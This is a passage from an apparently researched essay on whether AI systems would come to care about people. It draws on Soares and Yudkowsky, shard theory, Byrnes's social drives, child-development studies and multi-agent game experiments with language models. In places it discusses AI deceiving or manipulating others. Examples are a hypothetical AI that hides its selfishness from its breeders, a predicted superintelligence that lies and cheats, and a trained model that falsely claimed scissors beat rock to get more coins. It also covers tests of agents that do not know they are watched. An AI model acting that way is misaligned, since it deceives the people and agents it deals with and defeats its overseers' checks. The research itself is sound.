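Training on human text weakens Soares's claim about architecture, which was that an AI would model people in a different format from the one it used for itself. A language model learns to represent people before its developers train it to speak as an assistant, and it may reuse those representations for the assistant. This would reverse the order in humans, who may have started with a model of themselves and used it to understand others. The reviewer of Soares's post expected this kind of reuse, because machine learning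 tends to take shortcuts.

The supplement answers that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require getting drunk. That is true, but it doesn't tell us what happens when developers take a network that can predict people and train it to act on its own behalf. Still, a shared format wouldn't be enough to make an AI care about people. A con artist and an old man have very similar brains, and the con artist can use that similarity to rob him.

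### Would reflection remove kindness?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that even an AI that started out kind might not stay that way, because it will judge its goals by the preferences it already has. People do the same. We can learn that evolution shaped us to spread our genes and still prefer raising a few children we love to spending our lives at sperm or egg donor clinics. Similarly, an AI could understand exactly what its makers intended without wanting it, and it is liable to remove any beginnings of kindness they manage to give it.

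Their main example is curiosity. An AI with an urge to investigate odd things could learn to calculate how useful new information would be, and then do without the urge, just as a chess player can protect pawns without being attached to them. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend this reasoning to honour and friendship.

This argument applies well to kindness that an AI uses as a tool, because an AI that is polite only to get results loses nothing by switching to a method that works better. But an AI that wants a person to be well for his own sake would lose something it wants if it stopped caring about him. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* makes this point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he could foresee the deaths. By the same logic, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to stop wanting paperclips, so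 reflection would preserve its goal as well as it preserves Gandhi's.

The supplement section *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* grants that smarter and wiser people may tend to resolve their inner conflicts in favour of kindness. But it calls this a fact about some humans, and adds that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably just become more dangerous. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about people probably won't want to start. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI that already cares about people would stop.

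The difficult case is an AI that is only partly kind. Soares describes a person who enjoys being snide about rivals but has a slight doubt about it, thinks it over and stops. He uses the example to show that a faint motive can override a more obvious one. The faint motive here was the kinder one, so the example supports hope as much as fear. The philosopher Peter Singer argued from another inconsistency. People would save a child drowning in front of them but ignore distant children in danger, and he concluded that they should help the distant children too.

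The reviewer of Soares's post suggested that an AI that valued altruism and was glad that it did would try to avoid any change that would remove that value. The reviewer accepted that getting an AI to value altruism in this way would probably be difficult. Another commenter thought that a disposition to adopt others' values might last if the AI also used it to decide how to resolve its own conflicts, but only if someone designed the AI to do so.

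An AI's values might also depend on small accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their outlook on life to a single thought they had at around age six, and who doubt that it would have affected them the same way on another day. But these people might have grown up about as kind without that thought, so the anecdote is weak evidence that kindness in particular depends on such accidents.

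Soares also imagines an AI that is kind to individuals until it studies game theory and concludes that kindness is inefficient. But in the envelope game, an AI has a selfish reason to stay kind as long as its partners can see that it has started calculating and can then leave.

AIs may also be slower to rebuild themselves than this argument assumes. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI would threaten the original much as a superhuman AI threatens people, so most AIs would have good reason not to create one. Kindness might then last longer. But an AI can change its goals without rebuilding itself, just as people, Soares points out, sometimes become committed nihilists after reading a few philosophy books.

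## Does human upbringing show that caring can be trained?

Newborns have no friends to care about, but by age ten most children will help a friend even when it means giving up something they want. Their genes have hardly changed in that time, so whatever made them care happened inside one brain during one childhood. In 2022 a few AI researchers began to argue that this process is a better guide to machines than natural selection is. Natural selection took millions of years and nobody could repeat it, but billions of childhoods are under way now, and each one trains a brain that usually ends up caring about somebody.

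Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope of Oregon State University led this shift. They argued that people are a largely unused source of evidence about how a mind comes to have good values. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes their approach as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

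Critics replied that people are roughly equal in power, and that we treat animals, which are much weaker than us, rather badly. Defenders pointed to parents, who love babies that can't threaten them, and to people who refuse to eat animals. An engineer could find out how these people came to care and ignore the average person. The principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, which lift far more than any bird can. That is a good reason to look for the mechanism behind caring, though nobody yet knows whether it would scale up as well as flight did.

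### How a reward becomes a value

Turner and Pope's own account of the mechanism is called shard theory. It assumes that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out roughly random, and that the genome supplies some simple rewards, such as the pleasure of sugar. Their main example is a baby that comes to value juice:

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drinks. The sugar triggers a reward.
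2. The reward strengthens whatever activity in the brain led up to it, such as reaching for a pouch in view. Researchers call this credit assignment.
3. As the baby learns more about the world, the habit becomes more flexible. The baby turns round for juice behind it, and later walks to the kitchen.
4. Eventually part of the child's brain favours any plan that it expects to lead to juice.

Turner and Pope use "shard" to mean a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. A person's many shards compete to determine what the person does. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a social example in which seeing a friend smile triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and over time this creates a friendship shard.

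On this account, people come to value the juice and the friend, not the reward itself. Suppose you could press a button that gave you endless pleasure but killed your friend. Pressing it would produce more reward than the friendship ever did, but your friendship shard pushes your decision towards plans in which your friend is alive. This plausibly explains how a selfish reward could produce an unselfish motive, much as sexual pleasure does in de Waal's example.

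But the smile has to be rewarding in the first place, and a brain that enjoys smiles might learn to value being entertaining more than the friend's welfare. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a person's values as the result of both hardwired reward circuitry and experiences, either of which could vary, so shard theory doesn't claim that upbringing is enough by itself.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues tested part of the theory on a small neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The network pursued different goals in different situations, and the researchers could partly redirect it by changing eleven channels that tracked the cheese. The result supports the idea that training can produce several competing goals that engineers can find and edit, but concern for somebody's welfare is much harder to locate in a network than a goal like finding cheese.

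### What a genome can't specify

Turner also argued that evolution could not have encoded most human values in our genes. If you love your sister, your brain contains some pattern of connections that represents her. That pattern formed after you were born, in a place that your genes could not have specified in advance, so they cannot contain an instruction to value it. The genome can only provide crude signals, such as pleasure at warmth or a smiling face, and children have to develop their values by learning from those signals. If crude signals are enough for that, AI developers might not need a reward function that captures everything people care about.

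Critics pointed out that many human biases are partly heritable, so the genome must influence them. This doesn't refute Turner, because a gene could make a crude reward stronger or weaker without containing any information about your sister. But it means that apparently small differences in the rewards might matter a great deal.

Pope used the same distinction between genes and lifetimes against a common argument for pessimism. Some writers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. They cite our ancestors, who went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that most animals' knowledge dies with them, so a species can improve across generations only through its genes. Once humans began passing on what they had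 learned, knowledge could accumulate. AI developers already train new systems on what earlier generations knew, so Pope saw no reason to expect the same sudden jump. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that the essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

Pope's argument removes some reasons to fear AI, but it also weakens the argument from social animals. If natural selection is a poor model of AI training, the fact that it produced caring animals is little reason to expect AI to care.

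### Love in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell proposed a way around Turner's problem in a 2022 essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* ("LOVE in a simbox"). Cannell thought an AI that grows up among other agents would learn what they want without any special effort by its designers, because it has to predict them. The designers would then only have to connect this knowledge to the AI's own goals. But they would face the same difficulty as the genome, because they couldn't know in advance where in the network the knowledge would form.

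Cannell suggested that brains solve this through what he called proxy matching. An old, simple circuit responds crudely to something important, and a newer part of the brain gradually learns a much better representation of the same thing. The two tend to be active at the same time, which allows the brain to identify the new circuit and connect the old one to it. The match has to happen during a particular period of development, and it can go wrong in unusual surroundings, as when a gosling hatches beside a person and follows the person instead of a goose. Cannell thought engineers could do better by locating the relevant circuit in one trained AI and using it as the proxy in the next.

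The young AI would still need another motive for learning. Cannell expected this to be empowerment, a drive to gain as much influence over the future as possible. He thought this drive was probably necessary for general intelligence and obviously dangerous. The AI would start out selfish and become altruistic as it matured. He thought the main difficulty would be timing this change, and he proposed to work out the timing by testing many designs.

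The tests would take place in simulated worlds with magic and no computers. After a long struggle, the winning agent could either sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life or keep permanent power over the world. Human judges would watch from outside and could inspect the agent's thoughts. The agents wouldn't know that anyone was judging them. Cannell also wanted to keep out religions with an afterlife, because believers might behave well in the hope of a reward.

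Of the proposals from this period, Cannell's comes closest to testing how an AI behaves when it is sure that nobody is watching. But the test works only if the AI is raised without knowledge that would reveal it is in a simulation. Cannell warned that an AI that had read much of the internet could work this out and spoil the test, and today's language models have read a great deal about simulations and safety tests. An agent might also save the fellow villagers it grew up with in the simulation and still be indifferent to people.

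### Does empathy come free with learning?

In Millidge's explanation, empathy needs no special circuit because the badness of your own injury spills over to a friend's. The brain receives only a few simple rewards but has to judge a vast number of situations, many of them new. It therefore learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Ideas such as "I cut my finger" and "she cut her finger" are likely to overlap in the brain, because storing them as fully separate ideas would be wasteful. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge estimates that a brain that kept every idea about itself separate from the same idea about others would need about twice the memory and twice the experience.

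Millidge predicts that empathy is stronger the more another creature resembles you, and cites evidence that people empathise less with more distantly related species. He also expects more capable models to have wider empathy, but acknowledges that they might also draw finer distinctions.

Byrnes objected that experience would remove this spillover, and a simple example shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose a child's brain describes each event with two features, "someone is eating chocolate" and "it's me", and at first each predicts half of the one unit of pleasure that eating chocolate gives. When the child watches a friend eat chocolate, the brain predicts 0.5 units of pleasure, but the child feels none. If every such disappointment reduces the prediction by a fifth, ten of them reduce it to about 0.05. When the child then eats chocolate, the brain learns to attach nearly all the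 pleasure to "it's me".

Millidge accepted much of this. He replied that people do become less sensitive to others' feelings with experience, and that where empathy lasts, other circuits probably turn the initial shared feeling into a real reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He called the spillover a natural "hook" that engineers could strengthen. Byrnes thinks that the ideas keep overlapping after the shared motivation has gone, and that evolved social drives may use the overlap. So both men now think that lasting human empathy needs more than a general learning system.

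Selfish children may also learn to be kind because it benefits them, and then be unable to break the habit. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, Matthew Barnett argued that people learn that hurting others usually harms their own interests, and come to regard it as morally wrong. This also makes them more trustworthy, as commitment theory would predict. Byrnes answered that it is usually sensible to wear comfortable shoes and use a bookmark too, but nobody thinks it is immoral not to. He was also forbidden to drive throughout his childhood, yet started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. Something must make rules about other people feel different from rules about shoes, and Byrnes thinks it is an innate wish to be liked and admired by the people we admire.

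### Byrnes's social drives

Byrnes's main reply to hopes based on upbringing is that children don't start with a blank reward function. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single circuit deep in the human brain produces four kinds of reward. Which one you get depends on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether they are thinking about you:

| | You see them as a friend | You see them as an enemy |
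|---|---|---|
| **They are thinking about something else** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |
| **They are thinking about you** | Approval Reward: you want them to like you | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes argues that a learned desire lasts only if the reward function keeps supporting it. An AI that grew up in a loving family without Sympathy Reward would learn how to please its parents, but it would stop pleasing them once doing so no longer got it anything it wanted.

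Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't refer directly to learned ideas, and uses spiders to explain how a drive can still respond to them. A genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for good reasons to believe that one is nearby. With the detector alone, you could stop being afraid by closing your eyes. He therefore proposes that the brain also learns to predict when the detector will fire, and that these predictions can trigger real punishments and rewards. In the same way, news that a distant friend is in pain can hurt even though you can't see her.

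This circuit is still a hypothesis, and even if it exists, it wouldn't make people reliably kind. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, but you can end that feeling by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see him as an enemy. Byrnes finds it less puzzling that people look away from someone in pain than that they ever keep paying attention. He thinks one reason they do is that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

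### Twins and orphans

If kindness depends on innate drives, some children should turn out callous even in good homes. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales, using teachers' ratings of how much guilt and concern for others the children showed. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate the influence of genes by comparing how alike the two kinds of twins are. Viding and colleagues attributed about 67% of the difference between the most callous children and the rest to genes, and none to the home the twins shared. They also attributed more of the serious bad behaviour to genes in callous children (81%) than in other badly behaved children (30%).

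These figures support Byrnes, but they explain only the differences among children in that sample, most of whom had a reasonable upbringing. Food would similarly explain little of the difference in height among well-fed children. Showing what upbringing contributes requires a comparison with children from much worse homes.

Researchers in Bucharest, Romania, randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions either to foster families or to the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about age 12, children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than children who never had. Boys assigned to foster families were less callous than boys assigned to the usual care, but girls showed no such difference. Because the children were assigned at random, the result for boys is good evidence that upbringing can affect how much a boy cares about others.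 The finding also fits the observation that orphaned young bonobos comfort others less than young bonobos raised by their mothers.

Another study followed Romanian children adopted into British families. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Those who had stayed longer were much more likely to have lasting problems, including unusual friendliness towards strangers. But about a fifth of this group had none of the problems the researchers looked for, at any age.

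Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children in the United States to study the influences of genes and upbringing together. In 2016 they reported that toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, even though they had little or no contact with these mothers. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother often praised the child. A good home may therefore partly offset an inherited tendency to be callous.

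These studies don't show what the genes do. Byrnes would say that callous children have weaker social drives. Millidge notes that people with psychopathy also tend to have dulled emotions, take dangerous risks and learn poorly from punishment. He suggests that their brains are generally bad at learning what is rewarding. On his account, an AI that learned well might develop empathy without any social drives. But all the children in these studies have human brains, with at least some human drives, so the studies can't show how a good upbringing would affect a mind without any human drives.

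### Byrnes's 2026 notes

Byrnes predicted in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever it was selfishly useful, unless someone invented a way to prevent it. He argues with an imaginary optimist who cites humans as evidence against this. Byrnes thinks people's own drives lead them to misjudge the question. One intuition he discusses in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) is that exploiting other people like machines is a strange exception rather than the obvious default.

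In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes asks what reward function could prevent this in an AI that learned as a brain does. He would leave out the two rewards for hostility. He wouldn't rely on Sympathy Reward alone, because an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward restrains this impulse in people by making them proud of being honest and of respecting what others want.

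That pride might not survive a large gap in power. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him, and a superintelligence might be certain that nobody could catch it. But he says he would be ashamed of a lie that the listener wouldn't mind, while annoying people by disagreeing with them in public hardly bothers him. So he seems to care more about being an honest person than about getting caught. He concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic".

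Whether pride in being honest would keep an AI honest may depend on how the pride develops. An AI that sought one person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because that person's reactions depend on how it comes across. Byrnes prefers to start from an innate dislike of being confused. He thinks his own dislike of confusion grew into a love of understanding things, then into admiration for people who explain them truthfully, and finally into pride in doing so himself. An AI with the same history might tell people unwelcome truths even when it could safely deceive them. This is Byrnes's favourite plan, though he also says that he hates it and expects it to fail. It relies heavily on his understanding of his own character, and an AI could be scrupulously honest with people without caring what happened to them.

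The AI would also have to recognise whom to care about. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and touch, yet some people worry about the feelings of flies and others have treated slaves as objects. Byrnes thinks engineers could build such detectors with ordinary machine learning, but he doesn't know how to guarantee that the AI's concern would still include people as it learned more.

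### Where the two sides agree

By 2026 the two sides agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. Byrnes shares Turner and Pope's view that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Pope also gives innate rewards an important role, and in late 2023 he and Nora Belrose wrote that our reward circuitry reliably gives people empathy for their friends, parental feelings and a desire for revenge. So both sides expect values to depend on rewards as well as experience. They also want engineers to learn from human drives without copying all of them. Neither side believes that a machine would come to care about people simply because it was intelligent and interacted with others.

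Belrose and Pope still disagree with Byrnes about how hard the engineering would be. They argue that developers can adjust an AI's whole network directly, and so have far more control than evolution had over our brains. Byrnes replies, in effect, that this control is of little use until someone knows what reward function to write, and that nobody does.

Byrnes's warnings also apply mainly to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. In the title of another post, from July 2026, Byrnes describes large language models as "(still) mostly powered by imitative learning" rather than reinforcement learning. A child who merely imitated kind people might stop when kindness was no longer in the child's interest, but a system trained mainly to imitate may have no selfish rewards that would make it stop.

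## Do AI systems that compete or learn together come to care?

If social life tends to make minds care about one another, researchers should be able to observe this in machines. They have bred simulated robots, trained small neural networks side by side, and given groups of language models shared food or money to manage. Many of these agents learned to cooperate. Their cooperation supports the social argument only if the motive came from their dealings with one another and not from their designers, and it supports the claim about caring only if they kept helping when it no longer benefited them.

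### Wild animals or dogs?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition will favour selfish AIs. Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, their differences affect how many copies they leave, and the copies resemble the originals. AI systems in a competitive economy could meet all three conditions.

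Hendrycks then argued that none of the mechanisms that led animals to help one another would protect people from much more capable AIs. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer. We often cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, which can do little for us. Kin selection favours relatives, and we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Group selection favours groups that outcompete other groups, and a group of AIs would probably do better without people unless we added something to it.

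All three routes could still work well among the AIs themselves, so the same pressures might produce AIs that are loyal to one another but hostile to people, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring communities.

Some people hope that wiser AIs will reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise pleasure might replace us with beings that get more pleasure from the same space and energy.

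In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer that this describes wild animals, whereas today's AIs are more like dogs. People often kill a dog that bites, or stop it from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. That process also meets the three conditions for natural selection, but it favours the opposite of selfishness. People likewise decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by fighting off rival models. And people have good reason to weed out AIs that seem selfish or deceitful.

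Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people control AIs' reproduction, so domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. An army could breed them to kill, as some breeders bred dogs to fight. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, they would go feral, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's fears would then be justified.

They also discuss an AI that understands what its breeders want and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. That is a fair defence of their claim about selection, but it would be little comfort if the selfishness had come from somewhere else, a possibility they leave aside.

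Domestication seems the better description of AI development so far. But it doesn't help the social argument much. Dogs are gentle with people mainly because people selected them for it, and living with other dogs would not have had the same effect.

### What a market selects by accident

Breeders can also lose a trait without meaning to. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not scheme.

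In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The average agent first wrote 309 tokens a round, so it lost about 209 units each time. At that rate, it would have used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. By the last round, agents had cut their writing roughly in half and their accuracy had fallen to 10%.

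The second market never rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy still fell because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. If an AI has to think longer to notice how its actions affect other people, a market that rewards cheap answers might remove that habit too, even though every customer would have preferred to keep it. The experiment involved only arithmetic, so this is a reason for concern rather than a prediction. Still, it weakens the hope that AIs will become what their buyers want.

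### Robots that share food

Kin selection is the easiest of these routes to test in machines, because an experimenter can decide exactly how closely related they are. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested it with simulated versions of a small wheeled robot in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Eight robots pushed eight pieces of food towards a white wall. A robot that delivered a piece could keep the reward or split it equally among the other seven. Each robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the 33 connections in its neural network. More successful robots were more likely to pass on their genes.

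Waibel and colleagues combined five degrees of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and ran each combination in 20 populations of robots for 500 generations. Hamilton's rule, r > c/b, predicted the result every time. The robots began by giving away about half of their food. Giving increased when r was above c/b, decreased when r was below it, and drifted when the two were equal.

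The unrelated robots are the most relevant to us. Suppose that keeping a piece of food earns a robot 1 point, while giving it away earns the others 100 points between them. If all eight robots deliver one piece each, they get 100 points each if they all give it away, but only 1 each if they all keep it. Yet with these payoffs, unrelated robots evolved to give away almost nothing, because a robot that kept its food while the others gave theirs away got 101 points, one more than if it had given its food away too.

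These robots couldn't remember past meetings, so they had no way to return a favour. The designers had also given them a neuron that controlled whether they shared, and evolution only adjusted it. The robots evolved altruism in the biologist's sense, which also covers a honeybee's sting, but a network with 33 connections is very unlikely to be able to care about others.

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with their own clones evolved to help them often. Robots paired with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping. For an AI model, its copies are like the clones and people are like the unrelated partners.

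### Agents that learn from reward

Selection works on populations, but most AI systems get their behaviour from training. In early reinforcement learning experiments, researchers let several agents learn in the same world, each with its own reward.

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents on two simple video games. In the first, the agents gathered apples, and each could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. In the second, two wolves got more reward if they were close together when one caught the prey, and they learned to hunt as a pair. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the hunting game, so greater ability helped them do more of whatever brought reward.

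Edward Hughes and colleagues tried harder problems in 2018. In one game, five agents ate apples from an orchard that stopped producing unless somebody left it to clean a polluted river. In another, the apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many. Agents that learned only from their own apples did badly. Hughes and colleagues then built inequity aversion into the reward:

felt reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

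Here α sets how much an agent's reward falls when it has less than others, and β how much it falls when it has more. Suppose Ann has ten apples and each of her four companions has two, so the average gap is eight. If β is 0.05, her reward falls by 0.4, from 10 to 9.6. Agents penalized for having more began to clean the river. Agents penalized for having less punished those who picked too many apples, which kept the orchard alive.

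Researchers have struggled to find any animal that reliably objects to having more than its companions. These agents did so because Hughes and colleagues had designed their rewards to penalize it. The experiment is good evidence that a social motive can help a group of machines, but it also suggests that the motive may not appear until someone builds it in.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues got AI agents to reciprocate without giving them a social motive. An ordinary learner treats its partner's behavior as fixed. When two such learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each finds that defecting scores higher, and both end up always defecting. Foerster's method, published in 2018, lets an agent take into account how its own moves will change what its partner learns. Agents that used it learned Tit for Tat, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Social Strategies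 with Large Language Models*. The method gave the agents a better understanding of their partners, and they cooperated because they could train each other to, much as a grocer might train a customer to pay on time.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Later work suggests that agents may not need this special method if they meet enough different partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at Google, described in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, in which agents played half their games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen strategies. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and the agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when they met only other learners or knew from the start who they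 were facing.

Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation back through three steps:

1. Meeting varied partners taught an agent to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game.
2. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. When the researchers stopped one from learning between games and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to take most of the benefit.
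3. When two extortioners met, each pushed the other towards cooperating more, until both cooperated.

This experiment comes closest of them all to what the social argument predicts, since selfish learners came to cooperate simply by interacting with a variety of other agents. But each agent cooperated because the other had put pressure on it. The partner in the second step could adapt but couldn't put pressure on the new agent, which exploited it. People might be in the same position if they had to adapt to a powerful AI that no longer needed to adapt to them.

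### Language models trained on their own reward

The agents in these experiments learned from scratch, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness before they play their first game. Piche and colleagues tested whether this earlier training keeps them from becoming greedy. They trained several open models on social dilemmas, rewarding each player only for its own points. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models began more cooperative than a purely greedy player and became greedy as training went on.

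In their most interesting game, two players divide ten coins. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players don't see each other's hands, but each can send one message before saying how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two honest players who let the winner take everything average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, which are worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, or 27.5 on average.

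Piche and colleagues compared three ways of training a player:

| What the training rewarded | Average points with a player of the same kind | Average points against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5, while the greedy player got 50.6 |
| Its own points, with allowance for how the partner responds | 41.6 | 26.2, while the greedy player got 30.0 |

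Players in the first row often told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway. When one such player trained against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should get more coins, and the larger model accepted this.

Players in the second row behaved most like agents that care, because their designers had made the other player's points count as much as their own. These players did very well together, but they had never needed to defend themselves, and a greedy player could take advantage of them.

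The method in the third row, a successor to Foerster's, produced players that rewarded cooperation and punished greed, although two of its eight training runs ended in greed. We can test whether such a player stays fair when fairness no longer benefits it by pairing it with a partner that never retaliates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it kept cooperating. But in the coin game it scored an average of 44.9 points to its generous partner's 37.1, and in a similar game without messages it scored 134 to 102.7, so its good behaviour was partly a response to the threat of punishment.

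### Does thinking longer make models less generous?

Without this kind of training, early chatbots were often overly kind. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than people usually do. GPT-4 was less forgiving in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), by Elif Akata and colleagues. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The players knew how many rounds they would play, so a perfectly selfish player would have defected from the start. GPT-4 didn't do that, but its refusal to forgive a single defection wasn't very friendly either.

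One-off games are a better test of caring, because nobody can return a favour afterwards. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put models in a group of four, where each could keep its points or contribute them to a common pool. The pool was doubled and split equally among the four, so a model got back only half a point for each point it contributed. Each model therefore always did better by keeping its points, though all four did best if everyone contributed.

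GPT-4o paid in 96% of the time when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps of reasoning first, it paid in only 33% of the time. They then compared models from four companies with versions built to reason at length, using 100 trials of each game:

| Ordinary model and reasoning version | Cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma | Paid into the common pool |
|---|---|---|
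| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

These results are awkward for the 2026 essay that called cooperation an attractor, because its author said that finding artificial agents that defect more as they become more intelligent would be a reason to change position. The results come fairly close to that, although reasoning longer isn't quite the same as being more intelligent. Claude's behavior also barely changed with longer reasoning, which suggests that reasoning doesn't have to remove whatever makes a model cooperate.

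The same models also gave points away when they had no selfish reason to. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give another, who has no say, so a selfish player gives nothing. But o1 gave away 42% on average, and R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, gave 28%. Perhaps these models had learned from human writing that people are expected to share a gift they control, and that defecting is the clever answer to the prisoner's dilemma. Either way, they hadn't learned to share or defect by living with other agents.

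Repeated play changed the models' behavior, but it didn't always make them more cooperative. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its companions by free-riding on their cooperation. The two models became more alike over time, as o1 grew somewhat more cooperative and GPT-4o less so. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

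*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in groups of seven over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them out, so when all seven shared a pool, the giver got back about 0.23 tokens for each one contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. The prompts didn't tell the models what to aim for.

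Llama 3.3 gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the game was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4, and its agents gave 5 or fewer about 69% of the time. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest. At the highest setting, it ended up with about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment may explain the loss, because each token spent on it took three from the punished agent.

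### When cooperation stops paying

Newer models seem to depend even more on incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas. In one-off games, all six always defected, whether or not they reasoned first.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games to give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the players first sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 points, a cooperator gets 2 points whatever the other player does, and a defector gets 1. Such contracts worked well, and so did a mediator that moves for any player who hands over their decision. The mediator might, for example, cooperate if both players have done so and defect if only one has.

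Playing repeatedly with the same partner also encouraged cooperation, but this effect shrank drastically when partners changed. The models usually explained their choices at least partly by self-interest. So they cooperated as long as it benefited them, like the grocery trader rather than the nurse.

Tewolde and colleagues gave the models selfish goals, so a model that defected may only have been following instructions, as a kind lawyer might when driving a hard bargain for a client. This explanation doesn't apply to o1-mini, which kept most of its tokens although nobody had asked it to.

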